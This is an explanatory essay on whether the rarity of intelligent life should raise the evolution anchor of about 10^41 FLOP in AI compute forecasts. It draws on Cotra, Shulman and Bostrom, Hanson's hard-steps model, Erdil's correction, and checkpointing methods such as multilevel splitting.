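# Does the improbability of evolving intelligence make it costly to engineer?

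## What is the evolution anchor, and why might luck make it too low?

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. It comes to about 10^41 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure a computer's work. Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence use this figure as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to create a machine as capable as a human. The reasoning is that natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should need no more computation than it used.

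This reasoning depends on how reliably natural selection produces human-level intelligence. If it does so on most planets that have life, then 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed for one success. If it does so on only one such planet in a million, Earth was lucky, and the estimate leaves out the computation evolution used on the planets where it failed. People disagree about how much such luck should raise the estimate, and about whether it should raise it at all when engineers are doing the searching.

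### Cotra's calculation

The 10^41 figure comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning a program whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for quantities in biology that might be about as large as the amount needed, and called them anchors. The table shows her median estimates beside the weight she gave each anchor, as summarised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. "Horizon" is the length of time a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

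| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 20% |
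| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor Cotra began with time. Almost all animals have neurons of some kind, so the first nervous systems probably date from about when animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago, which is of the order of 10^16 seconds. Next she needed the amount of computation going on at any one moment. Nematodes, a phylum of small worms, number somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second, which makes about 10^25 for all of them together. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms.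 But humans have been numerous only very recently, whereas tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout. She therefore took the typical animal of the whole period to be something like a nematode, with 10^21 of them alive at a time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The total covers every nervous system, including those of species that died out and of lineages that led nowhere near humans. It therefore already includes a great deal of failure, but all of it happened on Earth, where human-level intelligence eventually evolved. The calculation leaves out planets where it never did.

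Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe the figure as a "soft upper bound", which fits Cotra's treatment of it. She thought it very likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, and put the chance that it would not at about 10%. (This is the last row of the table, and is separate from the 10% weight on the evolution anchor itself.) She could see a case for 25%, but none for 50% or more. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by her estimate was the most of any training run in 2019. The worms in her calculation perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. She also saw ways in which engineers could do better than natural selection, but she left the estimate centred on 10^41, partly to make up for things she had not counted, such as the precursors of neurons.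 She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she warned that her quantitative estimates were still in flux.

Critics have disputed the number for reasons unrelated to luck. A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that an environment as coarse as a video game or a weather model would add about 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible. They also report a blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the last billion years atom by atom. They prefer a ceiling of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which they derive from the energy that reaches Earth.

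In an earlier paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) supposed that 10^25 neurons had been active over a billion years and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate them all in one year. They got 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations over the whole year. Cotra's figure is toward the low end of that range. The anchor is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) even before accounting for luck.

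The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. That doesn't settle whether the evolution anchor is a sound upper bound on the computation needed, because an upper bound can be sound even when the amount actually needed is far lower.

### What Earth's success shows

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces a human-like mind.

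Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere, because planets without intelligence have no one to study their history. This is called an observation selection effect. Since observers would find such a success in both scenarios, the success on Earth, the only planet where we know evolution has occurred, is not evidence for the first scenario over the second.

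Let p stand for the chance that evolution on an Earth-like planet with life produces human-level intelligence while the planet stays habitable. If planets succeed or fail independently, one would expect to go through 1/p of them for each success. The naive correction to the anchor multiplies it by this number:

corrected anchor = 10^41 FLOP × 1/p

If p is one half, the anchor doubles, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties. If p is one in a million, it rises to 10^47. Under Hard Intelligence it rises to 10^1041, which is too high to serve as a limit.

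The correction is crude. It counts every failed planet as having done as much computation as Earth, although a planet where neurons never evolved would have done no neural computation. It also leaves out the fact that a single run is more likely to succeed the longer it goes on. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil, who did allow for running time, thought the adjustment was likely to be within six orders of magnitude, and offered a further argument on which it would be zero. Still, the multiplier can be enormous if p is small enough, and the existence of humans alone puts no lower limit on p.

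### Hard steps and the late arrival of humans

The date humans appeared is more informative. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the sun's expansion will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so humans arrived after most of its habitable time had passed. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests intelligent life rarely evolves.

As Shulman and Bostrom reconstruct it, the argument compares three lengths of time. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth. Recent estimates put the planet's whole habitable period at about 5.5 billion years. The third length, the average time evolution would need to produce such a civilisation if a planet lasted for ever, is unknown. Biology determines that average and the physics of stars determines the habitable period, so there is no reason to expect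 them to be similar. Before considering when civilisation arose on Earth, we should therefore spread our belief about the average over many orders of magnitude. Only a small part of that belief will fall between one and ten billion years, and the rest will lie far below or far above the habitable period.

The date at which intelligence arose is then strong evidence against short average waits. Suppose, for simplicity, that intelligence arises in a single event with the same chance of happening every year. If the average wait were 10 million years, the probability that a planet would go 4 billion years without intelligence would be e^-400, or about 10^-174. If the average wait were a trillion years, only about one planet in 180 would succeed within its 5.5 billion years, but the successes would be spread almost evenly over that period, so one after 4 billion years would be unremarkable. The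 low success rate is not evidence against the long wait, because observers exist only on planets that succeed. The date therefore favors long average waits, and p is probably far below 1.

Carter's conclusion depends on the very broad starting distribution and on a chance of success that stays constant over time. Someone with independent grounds for thinking that the average wait is a few billion years need not accept that distribution. The chance of success would not have been constant if Earth's environment was unfit for complex life until late in its history. Shulman and Bostrom present the conclusion as provisional, pending other information.

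The same argument applies to a series of events. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are possible examples. Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates such steps with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour and the hardest takes a hundred hours. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about those that succeed. In the successful attempts, the three hardest locks each took about the same fraction of an hour, and this would be true even if one of them had an expected time of a million years, because any attempt in which a hard lock took its usual time would have run out of time.

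We can therefore infer something about the number of hard steps from the fossil record, but almost nothing about how hard they were. When n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of finishing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. So among planets that finish within their habitable period, the share that finish by a fraction f of it is f^n. By Hanson's figures, Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, which puts f at about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the share is 0.8^7, or 21%. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000, and intelligence would have appeared on Earth far earlier than expected. The timing is therefore evidence against long chains of hard steps. But a single step with an expected wait of 10^1000 years fits the timing as well as one with an expected wait of 10^11 years, and the two imply vastly different values of p.

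### Two ways of counting one's own existence

Whether to take a value like 10^-1000 seriously depends on an unsettled question in anthropic reasoning, the study of how to treat the fact that one exists as evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class is a product of successful evolution, whatever the value of p, so one's existence is no evidence about p, which could still be tiny. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, given that one exists, one should favour, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many observers in humanity's position as Hard Intelligence does, so someone who began undecided between the two must end up favouring Non-hard Intelligence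 by 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one would barely reduce this confidence. The rule does allow p to be some orders of magnitude below 1, since the galaxy looks empty and humans arrived late. One objection to the rule is that anyone who gives even the slightest prior probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

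Shulman and Bostrom regard neither assumption as established. A forecaster who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption can dismiss the astronomical multipliers, though perhaps not a factor of a thousand or a million. One who relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption alone can't dismiss even the astronomical ones this way, and has to ask what a small p would mean for how hard it would be to build a mind.

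### Two evolutionary arguments

The answer depends on which argument from evolution the forecaster is using. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two. The argument from problem difficulty is that a blind process found a design for human-level intelligence, so such designs cannot be extremely hard to find, and capable engineers will probably find one, though not necessarily by a method that resembles evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to simulate as much selection as natural selection performed in humanity's past, and that doing so will produce comparable results.

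The argument from evolutionary algorithms and the argument from problem difficulty both assume that human-level intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. If that assumption is false, the first argument is directly weakened, because engineers who copy natural selection also copy its failure rate. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these engineers might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get a result reliably. The effect on the argument from problem difficulty depends on why intelligence so rarely evolves. If hardly any algorithms produce general intelligence, the problem is hard for engineers too, and the argument fails. If most planets fail because of their geology or orbit, the argument is only slightly weakened, since someone designing a computer program doesn't need a suitable planet. The Hard Intelligence scenario obscures this difference because it attributes the low success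 rate only to a scarcity of workable algorithms.

The evolution anchor combines elements of both arguments. Cotra derives it by supposing that human ingenuity saves very little compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. That is close to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and on that reading a small p is a serious problem. But she also says that any training run of about the right size would confirm the hypothesis, whatever methods it used. The forecast requires a limit on how much computation engineers will need, and they are free to search in any way they like.

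The probability p describes natural selection on planets. Multiplying the anchor by 1/p assumes that an engineer's search would fail as often as evolution does, and for the same reasons. But whatever kept intelligence from evolving on other planets might not hinder someone trying to build it.

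## If evolution was lucky, how much would a blind rerun cost?

Suppose engineers could do no better than a blind rerun, which repeats natural selection in simulation without adding any knowledge, goal or guidance. Suppose also that life on their simulated planets fails to produce intelligence as often as life on real ones. Even then, 1/p is usually the wrong multiplier, because a simulation avoids two restrictions that real planets face. A real planet's star eventually makes it uninhabitable, and life on the next planet has to start from nothing. The operators of a simulation can run it for as long as they can pay for it, and they can copy what has evolved in one run into another.

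### How the chance of success grows with time

The saving depends on how fast the chance of success rises as a run gets longer. Suppose N steps must happen in a fixed order, and each has the same small chance of happening in any given year once the step before it is complete. Let λ be the rate at which a step happens, so that the average wait is 1/λ, and let T be how long a planet stays habitable. If λT is one in a thousand, the average wait for a step is a thousand times as long as the planet stays habitable, so the step is hard.

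Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, showed that when every step is hard, all the ways of dividing the available time among the steps are about equally likely. The first step might take 10 million years and the second a billion, or the other way round. Each combination of durations has a probability density of about λ^N. To get the total chance of success, we multiply this density by the volume of the set of combinations that add up to less than T. For two steps that set is a triangle, half of a square with side T. For three steps it is a sixth of a cube, and for N steps its volume is T^N / N!, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Hence:

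chance of finishing N steps within T ≈ (λT)^N / N!

The approximation holds while λT is small. If the steps have different rates, the product of those rates replaces λ^N. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, states the same law, with one small factor for each step.

The exponent makes 1/p misleading. With six steps, a run twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed, and one ten times as long is a million times as likely, provided that success is still improbable. Simulating ten separate planets for the ordinary length of time takes as much computation as the tenfold run, but is only ten times as likely to succeed as simulating one.

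Medical researchers have used the same mathematics to describe cancer since 1953 (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*). To become cancerous, a single cell has to collect several mutations, typically six or seven in humans, and the expected wait for each one in a given cell is much longer than a human life. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because a body has about 3 × 10^13 cells in which this can happen. Researchers have confirmed the power law in the timing of cancers, and sometimes use it to infer how many mutations a cancer requires. Nobody can check the law this way for the evolution of intelligence, because we know of only one case.

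The law is fairly robust, though. Hanson and colleagues show that it still holds if planets differ in how much life they carry or how fast that life metabolises. A single event can also count as several steps. They imagine a species that needs a suitable eye, hand and stomach at the same time, while the range of available eyes, hands and stomachs is slowly growing. The chance of getting all three together rises as the cube of time, so the event would add three to N.

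### Erdil's estimate

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Ege Erdil's criticism of the anchor. Erdil first worried that p might be small enough to make the anchor useless. John Schulman objected that running many independent computations and selecting one is much less useful than running a single computation many times as long. Erdil agreed, but he still needed a lower limit on p, because if p can be arbitrarily small, even a correction much smaller than 1/p can be arbitrarily large.

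Erdil took a value for p from the model of Hanson and colleagues, in which civilisations arise at random places, with a chance that grows as a power of time. They then expand at a constant speed and prevent others from arising in the space they occupy. Hanson and colleagues estimate how common such civilisations are by assuming that humanity's date is a typical time for one to begin. If they were much rarer, they would take longer to fill the universe, and most would begin long after today. This gives roughly one per million galaxies. Erdil put the distance between neighbouring origins at about a billion light years and estimated that a cube that wide contains around 10^20 planets, which gave him a p of about 10^-20 over some ten billion years.

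Erdil then assumed about ten hard steps. Running one planet 100 times as long would multiply its chance of success by 100^10, or 10^20, bringing it to roughly even odds. The correction to the anchor is therefore a factor of 100 instead of 10^20. With N hard steps, the correction is about 20/N orders of magnitude.

The table compares this rule with the exact running time needed for an even chance of finishing, in multiples of the habitable period. The last column is calculated from the hard-steps model and is not a published estimate. For each N, it starts from the λT at which p equals 10^-20 and gives the running time at which the chance of finishing reaches one half.

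| Number of equal hard steps (N) | λT for each step | Erdil's rule, 10^(20/N) | Running time for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-20 | 10^20 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^6 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^3 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10^-2 | 10^2 | 2 × 10^2 |

Erdil's rule leaves out the N! and applies the approximation even near even odds, where it no longer holds. These two simplifications largely cancel, and the rule is never off by more than a factor of three. If the simulated population stays about the same size, compute grows in proportion to running time, so the last column is also the compute multiplier.

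The saving depends heavily on the number of hard steps, and with only one there is essentially none. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number from two durations. They give Earth a window of about 5.4 billion years. If e hard steps have happened in that window, the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one should both be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Earth's remaining 1.1 billion habitable years imply 3.9 steps, and the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply 12.5. They settle on six as a cautious middle value, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Carter also favours about six, listing the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation as candidates. The multiplier falls from 7 × 10^6 for three steps to about 100 for twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's limit as six orders of magnitude,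 which is between the multipliers for three and four steps.

The figure of 10^-20 is less certain than the formula. Hanson and colleagues estimate that there are 7 × 10^7 galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, with an average of 10^8 stars each. By these numbers, a cube a billion light years across contains about 2 × 10^14 stars, so Erdil's 10^20 planets would require half a million planets for every star. If p is nearer 10^-14, the multiplier for six steps falls from about 4,000 to about 400. Erdil's p is also the chance that any planet, including a lifeless one, produces a civilisation that expands across the universe. The chance that an Earth-like planet with life produces human-level intelligence should be higher. Both points suggest that the correction is smaller than the figures in the table.

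However, the limit on p is only as reliable as the model it comes from. The model treats humanity's date as a random draw from the starting dates of expanding civilisations, which is itself an anthropic assumption. The table also holds p fixed as N changes, whereas in the model civilisations are closer together when there are more hard steps. For someone who rejects the model, the multiplier could be enormous even with the power law. If p were 10^-1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, ten equal steps would still leave a multiplier of about 10^100.

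The table counts whole habitable periods, but the evolution anchor covers only the time since the first neurons. Only the last one or two of Carter's six candidate steps fall in that time. With six equally hard steps and a p of 10^-20, the average wait for one step is about 3.9 trillion years. Cotra's population of tiny animals, at 10^25 FLOP per second, would perform about 10^45 FLOP during that wait. So a rerun that starts from simple nerve nets and has one hard step ahead of it would take about 10^4 times as much computation as the anchor, whereas the naive correction gives 10^61 FLOP.

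Erdil argues for making no correction at all. He claims that every capability relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, roughly since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated from those of gorillas. Hard steps rarely finish that quickly; with six of them in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than 10 million years is only about 1%. If he is right, evolution got lucky earlier, in steps such as the origin of life, and didn't need luck to get from apes to humans.

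The timing argument is sound, but the claim about which capabilities matter is disputable. Apes inherited brains, senses and an ability to learn that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Hanson suggests that the most recent hard step may have been a potential for language, which mammals acquired long ago but could not use until their brains had grown. If so, human intelligence depended on a lucky step that happened long before the quick, easy change that is visible.

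### Copying each success

Operators could save the same amount of computation without running any one simulation for trillions of years. Suppose they run a thousand simulated planets side by side and, whenever one completes a step, copy its life to all the others. Each step then takes a thousandth of the time but uses a thousand planets, so it requires the same computation as on a single planet. N equal steps take a total of N/λ planet-years, regardless of the number of planets.

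With copying, the average times needed for the steps add up. If there are six equal steps and p is 10^-20, each step takes an average of 720 habitable periods, so all six take about 4,300. An isolated planet has to complete all six within one habitable period, so the chances of the steps multiply. The chance of completing them all in order is about (1/720)^6 / 6!, or 10^-20, which means an average of about 10^20 planets for one success. The division by 6! accounts for the steps having to happen one after another.

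Carter explains hard steps with dice. He notes that two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Getting them takes 42 throws on average. If the player can set the first six aside and throw only for the second, the average falls to 12. Setting the six aside is an example of checkpointing, which means saving a search's progress after each success so that later failures do not send it back to the beginning.

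Checkpointing also helps with steps that extra running time cannot make more likely. Hanson and colleagues distinguish steps that life can keep attempting from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no recovery. Their example of something close to a try-once step is that life on the early Earth may have had only a billion years or so to stabilise its environment, or die. If one planet in a thousand passes such a test, running the other 999 for longer achieves nothing. An operator who saved the simulation just before the test could repeat that billion years until life passed. This would take about a thousand attempts, which would add roughly 185 habitable periods to the total simulated time. Running isolated planets instead would multiply the simulated time needed for everything else by a thousand.

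Researchers who simulate rare events rely on the same idea. Aldous and Vazirani named one version "go with the winners", according to *"Go with the winners"-Simulations*. *Substochastic Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2017) describes it as a search for the deepest point of a branching tree. A group of walkers starts at the root, and at each stage every walker moves down a random branch. A walker at a dead end jumps to the position of a randomly chosen walker that advanced. This continues until every walker is stuck. Without the jumps, almost all of them would get stuck early in a tree with many short branches and few long ones.

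Multilevel splitting applies this to an event too rare to wait for. Suppose the event has a probability of 10^-20, and researchers can define 20 levels leading to it. A run has a one in ten chance of reaching the first level, and the same chance of reaching each later level from the one before. The researchers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. They discard the rest, make ten copies of each survivor, and continue the copies with fresh random events so that they diverge. After 20 rounds, they have simulated 20,000 short segments, and about 100 runs have reached the end. Getting one success from independent runs would take about 10^20 full runs.

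In *Go with the Winners*, Grassberger uses this kind of cloning and killing to study polymers, sequence alignment and other problems. He attaches a weight to each partial configuration so that the final sample is unbiased. Someone who only wants one intelligent species could skip the weights, because they don't need to know how improbable that species was.

The operators still need a way to recognise progress. In the tree search, everyone can see how deep a walker is and whether it is stuck. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) names the choice of levels as a practical difficulty of splitting. For a simulated ecosystem, the operators would have to decide which of millions of species is a step nearer to intelligence, perhaps when the most promising one is a worm. If they chose badly, they would fill every run with copies of a dead end and delete the lineage they needed.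 Some necessary changes may also have no visible effect until later changes complete them.

A checkpointed search is not quite a blind rerun, because its operators have to judge what counts as an advance. A single longer run needs no such judgement, and neither does a single larger world in which organisms can migrate. In that world, if a mutation helps its carriers to reproduce, natural selection spreads it through the whole population, and the next step can then happen anywhere. If the population mixes well, a world with ten times as many organisms would be equivalent to a run ten times as long. But selection spreads only what is useful at the time. A change that is necessary for intelligence but brings no immediate benefit would stay rare, and most of the larger world would be no closer to the next step.

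### When one step is much harder than the rest

The table assumes that all steps are equally hard, which is the most favourable assumption possible. With copying, or with one long run, the expected cost is the sum of the average waits, and for a given p and number of steps, that sum is smallest when the waits are equal. Erdil's 20/N is therefore close to the smallest possible correction for his p, not a middle estimate.

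If three steps have λT equal to 10^-17, 10^-1 and 10^-1, their product divided by 3! is about 2 × 10^-20, so a planet's chance of success is nearly the same as in the table. The two easier steps take an average of ten habitable periods each, but the hard one takes 10^17, so the multiplier is about 10^17. That is about ten billion times the figure for three equal steps, and copying every success would reduce the number of habitable periods needed by a factor of only about 600 compared with isolated planets. A milder inequality between steps raises the multiplier less. If there are six steps, each ten times as hard as the last, an even chance of success requires about 2 × 10^5 habitable periods, compared with 4 × 10^3 for six equal steps.

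We should expect the steps to differ somewhat in difficulty. Anyone who accepts Carter's premise, that the average wait for intelligence could lie almost anywhere over many orders of magnitude, has reason to accept the same for each step, and six waits drawn from such a wide range would hardly ever be similar. Hanson once divided the difficulty equally as an illustration, though he said the real division might be uneven. He showed that nine biological steps, each with an expected wait of about thirty billion years, could help explain why no aliens have reached Earth. Those waits add up to 270 billion years, or 50 of Earth's habitable periods.

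We can't tell from the fossil record how much the steps differed in difficulty, as Hanson's example of five locks illustrates. The first lock takes 0.01 hours to open on average, and each later lock takes ten times as long as the one before, up to 100 hours for the fifth. In the attempts that open all five within an hour, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with 0.24 hours left at the end. The last three locks take similar times in these attempts, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third.

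The time needed to open all five locks depends on whether a failed hour means starting over. By these figures, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so someone who went back to the first lock after every failed hour would need about 10,000 hours. Someone who kept each lock open and carried on would need 111 hours on average, including 100 for the last lock. If the last lock took a million hours instead, the record of successful attempts would look the same, but the person who carried on would need about a million hours.

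Evenly spaced transitions in Earth's history are therefore compatible both with six steps of similar difficulty, for which a blind rerun would take a few thousand Earth histories, and with one step so improbable that no amount of copying would make the rerun feasible. An early date doesn't prove that a step was easy, either. Hanson (1998) argues in a companion paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, that life could have appeared soon after the Earth formed even if its origin was one of the hard steps. He writes in *The Great Filter* that finding the hardest steps requires cues other than timing, such as how intrinsically difficult a step was, whether intelligence required it, and whether it happened only once.

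## Which causes of rarity would an engineer face too?

Engineers would probably direct their search rather than rerun evolution blindly. They would choose the goal, the starting point, the environment and which intermediate results to keep. Those choices can remove some of the obstacles that evolution faced. Evolution's luck should therefore raise the evolution anchor only to the extent that it was needed to overcome obstacles engineers would still face.

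### The expected cost of a directed search

Suppose engineers have to complete several steps to build a system with human-level intelligence. One step might be to find a network that can learn a new skill from a few examples. For each step they run trials, in which they build or train a candidate and test it. Let c be the computation that one trial takes, and let q be the per-trial success probability, the chance that one trial achieves the step. If trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, a step takes 1/q trials on average. If the engineers also checkpoint every success, the costs of the steps add up:

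expected cost = c₁/q₁ + c₂/q₂ + ... + cₙ/qₙ

This is elementary probability, not a published model of AI development. It also applies to a blind rerun with checkpointing, where each trial is one habitable period on a simulated planet and q is the chance that evolution completes the step in that time.

The per-planet probability p does not appear in the formula, so a low p matters only if its cause also lowers q, or makes trials expensive, for a step the engineers need. Suppose only one planet in a million has an orbit stable enough for large animals. This makes p a million times smaller but leaves the engineers' costs unchanged, because they can write a program without finding another such planet. Now suppose only one brain architecture in a million can support language. This also makes p smaller, and engineers who try architectures at random will need about a million trials.

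Whether a million trials is a lot depends on c. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom report that the simplest models of a neuron take about 1,000 FLOP per second, so a simulated bee brain would need about 10^9 FLOP per second. The bee would also need a simulated environment. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so a world of that quality would take 500 times as much computation as the bee's brain. In a rerun of evolution, the environment would add a negligible amount to the total because a vast number of animals share it. Simulating one bee and its world for a month would take about 10^18 FLOP. A computation the size of the evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, would be enough for about 10^23 such months.

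Trials with larger brains take more computation. At 10^15 FLOP per second, twenty years of activity in a human-sized brain takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The anchor is meant as an upper limit, so it fails only if the engineers' total exceeds 10^41 FLOP, which is enough for about 1.6 × 10^17 of these upbringings. If every trial of a step required a full upbringing, that step alone would exceed the limit only if q were below about 6 × 10^-18. A forecaster can therefore believe that q is one in a trillion and still accept the anchor.

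This margin depends on the engineers being able to recognise each success separately. If three steps each have a q of one in a million, and the engineers can test for each one, they need about three million trials. If nothing works until all three are in place, the chances multiply, and they need about 10^18 trials. If each trial takes as much computation as a human upbringing, the total exceeds the anchor.

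### Why human-level intelligence might rarely evolve

The table lists six possible causes of a low p. Several could apply at once.

| Cause of a low p | Effect on an engineer's search |
|---|---|
| Few planets have a suitable environment | Almost none, if engineers can supply the conditions in software |
| A necessary mutation, or combination of mutations, rarely occurs | Small if engineers know which change to make; otherwise it depends on how many changes they must try |
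| The trait is within reach, but selection does not favour it | Small if engineers can measure the trait and reward it |
| An early occupant of the niche blocks later, more promising organisms | Small, because engineers can set the occupant aside and try something else |
| Very few designs work, and no gradual path leads to them (scarce designs) | Large: q is low for engineers too |
| Later steps depend on an earlier feature that nobody has noticed | Possibly large: q stays low until a design happens to include the feature |

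The same p can therefore imply very different multipliers. If p is 10^-12 entirely because of the environment, the multiplier should be close to 1. If it is 10^-12 because only one design in a trillion works, engineers who can search no better than evolution did need about a trillion trials. Whether the anchor holds then depends on the cost of those trials.

### Selection without intelligence as a goal

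Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and intelligence often does not. Shulman and Bostrom note that cleverer animals may use more energy or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they gain much from being able to learn. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that depend on it.

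Much of the selection that does occur is unrelated to intelligence. Hosts and parasites, for example, continually evolve defences against each other, which makes neither more intelligent. A human experimenter who saw that one change was harmful might avoid similar changes, but natural selection cannot, so mutations that have always been lethal keep appearing. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a much better one exists.

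An engineer can reward intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest using tests that gradually get harder, so that each small advance earns a reward even if it would have been useless in the wild. Engineers who see that a search is stuck can make it explore more widely. They may also be able to test a candidate in far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime. Having a goal can thus both raise q and lower c.

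The absence of such a goal in nature may be one reason p is low. Perhaps on most planets no lineage ever spends long in circumstances that favor greater intelligence, and Earth was lucky to have one that did. Engineers can create those circumstances whenever they like, so luck of this kind is no reason to raise the anchor.

Evolution was wasteful even on Earth, where it succeeded. Small animals like nematodes account for most of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, and hardly any of that computation tested whether a slightly more intelligent nematode would do better. Engineers could omit much of that computation, so they might need considerably less than 10^41 FLOP.

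How much less computation an engineer would need is unknown. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they can find no basis for even a rough estimate. Their argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the savings being large. The fastest computer at the time performed about 10^16 operations per second, and their upper figure for rerunning evolution in a year was 10^44 operations per second, so they thought closing the gap might take as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

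Savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude would reduce an anchor of 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16 FLOP. The last figure is not believable, since a human brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude make sense only at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which assumes a very detailed simulation of every neuron. In that case, a large part of the savings would presumably come from using simpler neurons, which engineers could do without improving the goal.

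Even the smallest of the three figures is almost as large as the biggest correction for luck that Ahuja and Schmidt report from Erdil, six orders of magnitude. But subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, because the savings depend on why intelligence is rare. Graded tests help if there are partly intelligent designs to reward. If such designs are scarce, almost every candidate gets the lowest mark on every test, and the engineers learn nothing about where to look next.

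The engineers also need tests that reward general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention that the algorithms that beat humans at chess are hard to adapt to other tasks. Someone who rewarded skill at chess would get a specialist, however many trials they ran. A sceptic could argue that general intelligence develops only in an environment as varied as our ancestors'. In that case each trial would take a lot of computing power, and if the simulation had to be accurate down to the level of atoms, trials would be impossible. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment that most closely imitates nature is the best one for producing intelligence. They expect that an artificial one could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. This is plausible, but they give no example of such an environment.

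Some forecasters give the anchor less weight because of these inefficiencies. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, and he would reduce the anchor's weight from the original 10% to 3%.

### Would an AI designer have to repeat the hard steps?

Engineers don't have to repeat every step that evolution took, and whether they would have to repeat the improbable ones depends on which steps those were. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveys the published lists of candidates for these improbable, or "hard", steps. The five most popular are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*.

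All five appear to meet three criteria that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986. The step must have happened only once. It must involve many genes, because such a trait would probably leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that had lost it. And it must have been necessary for an intelligent species to exist. The five are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, which is roughly the even spacing expected of hard steps.

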